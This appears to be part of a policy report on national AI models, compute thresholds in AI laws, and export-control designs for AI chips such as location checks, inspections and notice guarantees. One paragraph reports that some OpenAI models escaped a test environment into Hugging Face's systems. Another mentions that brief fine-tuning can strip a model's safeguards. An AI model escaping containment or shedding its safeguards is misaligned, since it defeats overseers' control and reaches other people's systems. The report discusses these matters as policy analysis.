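Most national models are trained with too little computing power to fall under the strictest legal duties. The EU AI Act imposes extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

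| Model | Estimated training operations | Extra duties triggered by size |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1, South Korea | 2 × 10²⁴ | None in the EU or California |
| Apertus, Switzerland | 6 × 10²⁴ | None in the EU or California |
| Largest Chinese models with estimates | 2 × 10²⁵ | EU |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | About 10²⁶ | EU, and California if above 10²⁶ |

The first two estimates use a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴, operations. South Korea's AI law also sets its safety threshold at 10²⁶ operations, fifty times as high.

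Lighter duties are reasonable if a model is less capable and therefore less dangerous. But fixed computing thresholds become more lenient as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. A developer in mid-2026 could then use 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, less than A.X K1 used, to match a model that needed 10²⁵ in mid-2024. Adapting an existing model is even less likely to trigger extra duties, but Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

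Leading American developers publish safety tests with their major models, and a June 2026 executive order set up a process for the government to review such models before release. Smaller national models get less attention from outside testers. AISI, the British institute, chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its comparison because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, a standard that a small country's translation model is unlikely to meet.

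Companies' safety commitments differ less than their legal duties. Cohere, G42, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati institute behind Falcon all signed the same voluntary commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic at a 2024 summit in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

Published tests do not guarantee safe operation either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame weak isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards. They argue that keeping AI systems contained is a skill any organisation can practise, even one without a leading model of its own.

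### Do more builders make AI less safe?

The danger from a national programme depends on whether it publishes a model and how capable that model is. When a ministry switches from an American service to running an open-weight model itself, the American company can no longer watch for misuse or close accounts. The loss is small if the users are civil servants translating documents. Publishing a modest national model also adds little danger, because an attacker can already download Kimi K3. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, so another 21 hardly matter unless they can do something new.

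A successful allied project at the frontier would pose a more serious safety risk. Leicht discussed a cheaper alternative with 80,000 Hours, in which allies would publish open models about four months behind the American leaders. Defenders would have only about four months to prepare before terrorists and hostile states could use each new ability. Keeping the models closed would avoid that problem but still add another developer whose security could fail.

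Having more countries build AI can also weaken oversight, because governments may gain a financial interest in the companies they regulate. Canada, for example, is investing in Cohere and may later have to decide whether a Cohere model is safe enough to release. This conflict of interest is a reason for concern, but it does not show that Canadian standards have fallen.

There are also signs of common standards. China's draft uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California, and its commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice. However, the Chinese threshold determines whether a developer needs an export licence, not whether it must test the model.

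National programmes can also add people who know how to test AI. Cohere has committed to work with Canada's AI safety institute, which could give the institute practical experience with a large developer subject to Canadian law. The benefit will depend on whether the institute can test models before release and publish what it finds. But Britain built one of the strongest testing institutes while its most capable AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belonged to an American company. A government that mainly wants safer AI can therefore pay for testers without paying for a national model.

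## Can conditions be written so that recipients accept them?

A condition can lead a recipient to build its own AI for three main reasons: compliance is burdensome, the supplier might withdraw access even if the recipient complies, or the recipient had no say in the terms. Most proposals for better conditions address only one of these. Under the decision model above, making supply more certain should help more than making compliance less burdensome.

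| Design | Recipient's main duty | Who checks | How access could still end | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier licences for secure chips | Buy certified chips | US government | Officials revoke the certificate | On paper |
| Location checks | Let chips report where they are | Chip maker and US government | Supplier stops new deliveries | In use at some data centres |
| Chips for inspections | Regulate AI and admit inspectors | International agency | Members stop exports after a failed inspection | On paper |
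| Packages with testing tools | Guard chips and screen customers | Supplier, while the recipient tests models | American operator closes the account | Some parts in use |
| Guaranteed notice | Keep to the existing terms | Court or arbitrator | Notice runs out, or an emergency | On paper |
| Joint standards | Follow rules it helped to write | Whoever the parties choose | Supplier changes its export rules | Partly tried |

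### Easier licences for more secure chips

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed cutting the Diffusion rule's licence-free allowance from about 1,700 advanced chips per company a year to 200, worth about $5 million, in less trusted countries such as India, Malaysia and Singapore. Buyers could still have 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Chip makers would have to prove that the features worked, and officials could revoke a certificate at their discretion.

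This would require little effort from the recipient but offer no reward. An Indian company would get the same number of chips as before if it accepted the new features, and far fewer if it didn't. Recipients would have more reason to welcome a version that kept the old limit and allowed certified chips beyond it, but the proposal mentions this only as an alternative.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggested a better reward: exempting chips with agreed security features from any new restrictions. That would reduce the risk of losing access as well as the cost. Data exports provide a precedent. Since 2016 American companies have been able to send sensitive technical data abroad without the usual restrictions if they encrypt it to a set standard, and all the big American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

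The United States has also eased terms for a whole country. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* reports that on 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE into a more favoured export category, which made AI chips easier to get. Two months earlier the Emirati ambassador in Washington had said of American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying." That was true of chips, but the UAE was still building its own models. In October the presidential adviser Faisal Al Bannai called a country that cannot control a model's weights "a hostage", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026).

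### Chips that report their location

A chip's response time can show roughly where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between them. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

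The location check shows only the broad area a chip is in, not what the chip is doing. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the loss of contact would alert the authorities. Faking the locations of thousands of chips would probably take a hostile state with physical access to them, according to rebuilding.tech.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about 1% of the 11 million AI chips that American companies probably produced in 2025, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

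Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. Its leaders agreed in early December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that chip makers could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals, and that the act would not let anyone disable a chip. The version that a House committee passed 42–0 in March did not require tracking hardware, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

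A recipient might accept all of this and still worry about future laws. Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans to propose in 2027 that every advanced processor be required to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could then switch off a chip by not renewing its licence.

Nvidia has argued against any such switch. Its security chief compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and said it would be a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia would lose sales if foreign buyers distrusted its chips, so it has an interest in arguing this. But CNAS, which supports controls built into chips, gives a similar warning about the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a back door that let officials read private data.

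An operating licence could also protect the buyer if it lasts long enough. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it works and then slows down or stops. If the chip had no other remote control, the supplier could not cancel a licence it had already issued. A licence for two years' work would therefore give the buyer two years' notice of a cut-off, but one for a week's work would offer little protection.

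In *Part III* of a series on chip security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival blocs could build the controls together. Each device would have one security processor from each bloc and would lock if the two disagreed, so neither bloc could exploit a secret back door on its own. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. However, either bloc could presumably still shut a device down by making its own processor give the wrong answer, so the design protects better against spying than against a cut-off. A country outside both blocs would also have to trust them not to work together.

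Checking production would be difficult too. If inspectors thoroughly tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single one. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

### Chips in return for inspections

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty modelled on nuclear safeguards. A member would regulate its most advanced AI developers, track its chips and eventually let an international agency inspect its largest data centres. In return, it could import large numbers of the best chips. A country that failed inspection would lose this access but could regain it by correcting the problem. The rules would cover less than 1% of high-end chips.

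This plan would require more of recipients than the other plans do, but it would also give them more certainty, because an agency would judge them against published rules. In June 2026, by contrast, foreign users of Fable 5 had no test they could pass. A treaty could also give recipients a vote on the rules, but the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment would still have most of the power, since Belfield's plan can work with only a handful of them.

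Belfield expects this hierarchy to cause resentment, and thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia in particular could object if they lost access because they lacked suitable regulation. He accepts that the treaty would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, but replies that existing export controls already do so and that independent chip production is years or decades away. That reply is now weaker for China, whose own chip makers supply more than half of its market, but it still holds for nearly every other country.

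Data centre owners could object that inspectors might learn their secrets. The American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason. Belfield proposes limiting what inspectors see. They could visit only the largest sites and check randomly chosen chips for signs that someone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The monitoring could use cryptographic tests that show whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. This would protect a company's designs better than a full inspection, but it would reveal much less about whether the company's models were safe.

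Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also wants an international body and checks built into chips, but he emphasises what recipients would get more. He argues that restrictions without an approved alternative push users towards smugglers and unsupervised providers. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of them visible to auditors. A poor country that cannot fill a large data centre would gain more from such access than from permission to buy thousands of chips.

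The nuclear precedent suggests none of this would happen quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, by Belfield's count thirteen years after it was founded.

### Testing tools and private computing

IFP recommends adding a "sovereign evaluations toolkit" to the packages in the American AI Exports Program. The toolkit would include software for testing models and the computers to run it, so that a recipient could check models for weapons-related abilities, weak safeguards or breaches of its own laws. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, would keep the recipient's data private and let officials test a closed model without seeing its weights. In return, recipients with direct access to large amounts of computing power would have to verify customers and protect the chips from theft and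 smuggling.

The package gives recipients some say and reduces their fear of spying, but they could still lose access. IFP prefers data centres run by American companies, partly because those companies can revoke access. It also presents long-term dependence on American infrastructure as an advantage. A government worried about being cut off would probably see that dependence as a reason to keep a fallback.

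Confidential computing is already on sale, and Britain has shown how useful national testers can be. Its AI Security Institute published test results for Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). The European Commission has stronger legal powers, but by May it had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A toolkit is of little use if the developer won't let a government test the model, so the package would also have to guarantee access.

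### Guaranteed notice

After the June cut-off, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said Europe was not a security risk and asked for cooperation on powerful models. The Commission also warned against measures that discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). But no supplier government appears to have promised to notify its partners before ending their access.

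Such a promise might give recipients that meet the existing terms 90 days' warning of a withdrawal, a written reason for it and the right to take the dispute to an arbitrator. This would directly reduce the risk of a sudden withdrawal, but it would not make the terms easier to meet or give recipients a say in writing them. Ninety days would have been more than enough to settle the Fable 5 dispute in June. The agreement should also specify how access will be restored, to prevent long waits like the EU's for Mythos 5.

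Officials can't wait 90 days if a model is helping people attack hospitals, so the guarantee would need an emergency exception. The exception would need limits, or officials could use it to avoid the guarantee altogether. For example, an emergency suspension could end after two weeks unless officials published their reasons, and it could apply to the supplier's own citizens too. Officials would then think harder before using the exception.

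A supplier government also cannot fully bind its successors. The Diffusion rule lasted four months, and a new president could drop a guarantee just as easily. A law would be harder to reverse. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress is considering, would give it a larger role in changes to export rules. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, this could make it harder for future administrations to loosen limits on China. Congress could similarly make it harder to tighten limits on allies. Physical possession of the chips is even more reliable, since chips without an off switch keep working after a change of government.

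A supplier that offers generous terms would still have some leverage. AI chips go out of date within a few years, as Belfield points out, so buyers regularly need new ones. The supplier could guarantee the chips already installed and still refuse to sell the next generation to a country that broke its promises. It would give up the power to stop misuse immediately, which is a serious loss with a hostile buyer but a much smaller one with a reliable ally.

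### Standards written with recipients

Officials in recipient countries have asked for a say in safety standards. In October 2026 Al Bannai called for independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology, and said that developers should not be the only ones to certify their own models. A week later the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, called for global agreement on guardrails, especially for autonomous weapons, according to The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026). The president of the Eurogroup, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, had said in May that AI needs international governance frameworks, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*.

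Joint standards should make conditions easier to meet as well as less resented, because recipients can propose checks they already carry out. The UAE, for instance, requires AI agents in its federal government to connect to a central monitoring system. A supplier could accept that system's records instead of demanding a second set.

The UAE has already helped to write its own security terms. The Emirati company G42 designed a "regulated technology environment" for its chips with advice from Microsoft and the US government. After the July upgrade made exports easier, the head of G42's cloud unit, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company would keep these controls, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). Keeping them would be consistent with G42 regarding the rules as its own, but it would have good reason to do so even if it disliked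 them, because it needs to reassure Washington and strict security helps it attract American customers.

Having a say in the conditions does not necessarily stop a country from building its own AI. Al Olama expects governments to develop their own models so that they are not "at the mercy of a company". He accepts that this creates more ways for AI to harm people, but thinks governments will also learn what their tools can do.

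Signing a declaration does not guarantee a supply of chips either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Two days later, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on shipping advanced chips to Singapore.
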